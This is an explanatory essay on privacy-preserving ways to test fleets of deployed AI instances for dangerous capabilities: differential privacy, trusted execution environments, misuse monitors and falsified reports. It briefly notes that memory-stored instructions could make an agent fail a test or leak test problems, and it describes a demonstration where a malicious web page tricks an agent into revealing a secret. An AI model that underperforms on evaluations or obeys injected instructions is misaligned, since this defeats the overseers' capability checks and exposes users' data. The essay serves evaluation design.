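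Adding noise to the sum increases the number of tests needed when the sample is small, because a reported total of zero no longer proves that the true count is zero. Suppose the assessor wants at most a 5% chance of passing a fleet in which 0.1% of instances exceed the threshold, and at most a 5% chance of failing one in which none do. That takes about 7,000 tests with the noise and 2,995 with an exact count.

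Using small groups increases the total noise further. According to Paulik and colleagues, the work in secure aggregation grows with the square of the number of devices, which limited groups to hundreds of devices. If an assessor split 3,000 instances into ten groups and added noise to each group's total, the combined noise would have a standard deviation of about 4.5, which is more than the three exceeding instances expected at the tolerance.

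The privacy loss also adds up over repeated surveys. An instance that is sampled in four rounds at ε = 1 has a total ε of 4, and the factor e^ε rises from 2.7 to about 55. Drawing a fresh sample each round avoids most of this because few instances are drawn twice.

Apple uses differential privacy to learn which prompts are popular in Genmoji, its emoji generator, among users who opt in. In a statement quoted by TipRanks, Apple says there is a mathematical guarantee that "unique or rare prompts aren't discovered". Under such a guarantee, an assessor can count rare instances but cannot learn what any one of them contains.

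### Bringing the memory and the test together

Secure aggregation protects the answers, but it doesn't stop device owners from extracting the test problems. If an assessor sends hazardous biology problems to 3,000 devices, and each owner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting and publishing them, the chance that at least one owner does so is 95%. Harmless substitute problems would reduce the damage from a leak, but they might not measure the same skill.

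Many devices also lack the power for a long test. *Forget to Improve* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run on small devices, learn by storing experience, and have tight limits on working memory, energy and communication. In its benchmark, the full store of experience took up only 287 kilobytes. Sending a store that small to a server would be far easier than running a hundred long agent tasks on the device.

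Confidential computing can do this without exposing the memory. A *trusted execution environment* (TEE) uses hardware to isolate a program and its data from the machine's operator. In *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a fingerprint of the software inside the TEE, and a remote user compares it with the expected fingerprint before sending any data.

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a production system that Google has built on this basis. A device encrypts its data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it. A key service, itself inside a TEE, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the policies and the service's software in a public log, so outsiders can check what may happen to the data. The results leave the TEE only after the program has added differential-privacy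 noise.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to run almost any Python program, including model evaluations. Google already uses it to train models for its Android keyboard. The program is public, but it can load unpublished material when it runs. An assessor could use this feature to keep hazardous problems off users' devices. However, the operator supplies this material unencrypted, so an outside assessor would need a further safeguard to hide the problems from the provider.

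The same arrangement would suit a tenant that keeps its memory on its own servers. The tenant has the memory and the provider has the model's weights, so neither can run the test alone. A TEE could receive both, along with the problems, and release only the result.

Companies already run language models in such environments in production. Daly and colleagues list services from Apple, Google and Meta that process users' requests in TEEs or similar systems, and *Apple’s AI pitch will live or die by its privacy promise* (Preston, 2026) reports that Apple's service is expanding to Google's servers. In 2025, Google's analytics system used a small model with 4 billion parameters, and Google planned to add graphics processors for models above 20 billion. None of these published systems runs dangerous-capability tests, so running those tests in such environments is still a proposal, although the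 components already work.

TEEs have weaknesses too. Cheu and colleagues warn that the size of encrypted data, a program's timing and its memory access pattern can leak information. They also have to assume that the hardware maker does not collude with the provider.

### Why summaries of conversations are not enough

Companies already study private conversations in bulk, though the results are not necessarily evidence about capability. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) turns millions of conversations into descriptions of common uses. A model extracts the main point of each conversation, leaving out identifying details. The system groups similar conversations, describes each group and discards groups with few conversations or users. A model then checks the descriptions for private information. These safeguards don't formally guarantee privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how to extract private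 information from Clio's output. Google's system adds a formal guarantee. It has used a model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) to sort transcripts from the Recorder app by topic, releasing only totals with random noise added.

Such summaries show what people ask for, but a capability test has to give every instance the same difficult problems, including ones its user would never pose. For example, a microbiologist's instance may contain the missing step of a dangerous procedure even though she has only used it to plan harmless experiments.

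Discarding small groups also removes the cases an assessor most wants to find. If the fleet's 1,000 exceeding states came from 40 unrelated projects, each with 25 users who had one relevant conversation apiece, a minimum group size of 50 conversations would hide them all. Topic totals still help in planning a sample, for example by showing whether laboratory work is common enough to justify its own stratum.

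Two newer systems monitor business customers for misuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for suspicious patterns across related requests while the content stays on the customer's servers or in storage encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a problem. The system does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system that can store the data in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic is rolling it out in phases from autumn 2026 as an alternative to the 30-day retention it had introduced for its strongest models.

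Both detect what users and agents do, so they would not flag a capable instance that nobody misuses. But they show that large companies will accept automated checks inside systems they control. An assessor could ask for a capability test on similar terms.

### False reports

Users and tenants who run the test themselves can falsify the result. If one user in a thousand sent a false 1 as a joke, these false reports alone would equal the tolerated share of exceeding instances. A tenant whose adapter exceeds the threshold has a stronger motive to send a false 0. If half of all exceeding instances sent a false 0, the required sample, in which every instance must report 0, would double in size.

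Apple's check that a device is genuine has worked at scale since at least 2021, but it does not rule out tampering with how the device calculates its score. Remote attestation is stronger because it shows which program produced the score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies remote attestation to AI safety benchmarks, and *AgenTEE* (2026) addresses how to protect agents while they run on small devices.

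Even a genuine test can receive false input. A tenant could load an empty memory instead of the one in use and pass with a score that is accurate only for the empty memory. To prevent this, the provider's software could record a fingerprint of the memory each time the service uses it, and the test could accept only a memory whose fingerprint was recorded recently. No published system appears to do this for capability tests. The agent may also store anything it reads in its memory, including instructions to fail a test or send the test's problems elsewhere.

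Another proposal is for the assessor to check the whole process by secretly adding specially built instances that are known to exceed the threshold. If the test has a sensitivity of 0.8, adding 30 of them should raise the total by about 24, far more than the privacy noise. If the total hardly moved, that would show that the system was broken or its results were being falsified.

### Following up a hidden result

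If the total suggests that five instances exceed the threshold, the assessor doesn't know which five and cannot inspect their memories or tell whether they share a file. Most first flags would be false alarms, so the program has to retest every flagged instance automatically before it counts the result. The assessor has to write that rule before the draw because no one can ask for a retest afterwards.

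OpenAI and Anthropic leave it to the customer to investigate misuse alerts. The customer sees the full alert and, in OpenAI's system, may choose to share content with the company. This works when the customer is the victim, for instance of stolen passwords, but less well when the customer could lose its adapter because of the finding. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's private-infrastructure team, lists appeals and incidents among the unsolved challenges.

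A second model could investigate inside the TEE. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that records every disclosure of a user's data, including its exact content and recipient, before the data leaves. The user can read this log, and the provider cannot secretly alter it. In a demonstration, a malicious web page tricked an agent into revealing a secret. An investigating agent then examined the stored messages inside the TEE and reported the cause to the provider without repeating the secret. Recording disclosures added 0.44% to the running time of a benchmark of agent tasks.

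An investigator of this kind could report that an instance passed the biology test because of a shared skill file, and name the file without revealing anything else in the memory. Shiina and colleagues demonstrated the method on one case with invented data, and nobody appears to have tried it on a capability test. The method would weaken the guarantee of differential privacy, because a report about one instance reveals that the instance exceeded the threshold. The assessor would have to tell participants in advance that a high score leads to such a report.

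To reveal less, the program could automatically switch on stricter safeguards for an instance that exceeds the threshold, without telling anyone which instance it was. The user might still notice the change and guess the reason. A false alarm would also be hard to appeal, because no one outside the TEE could see the evidence.
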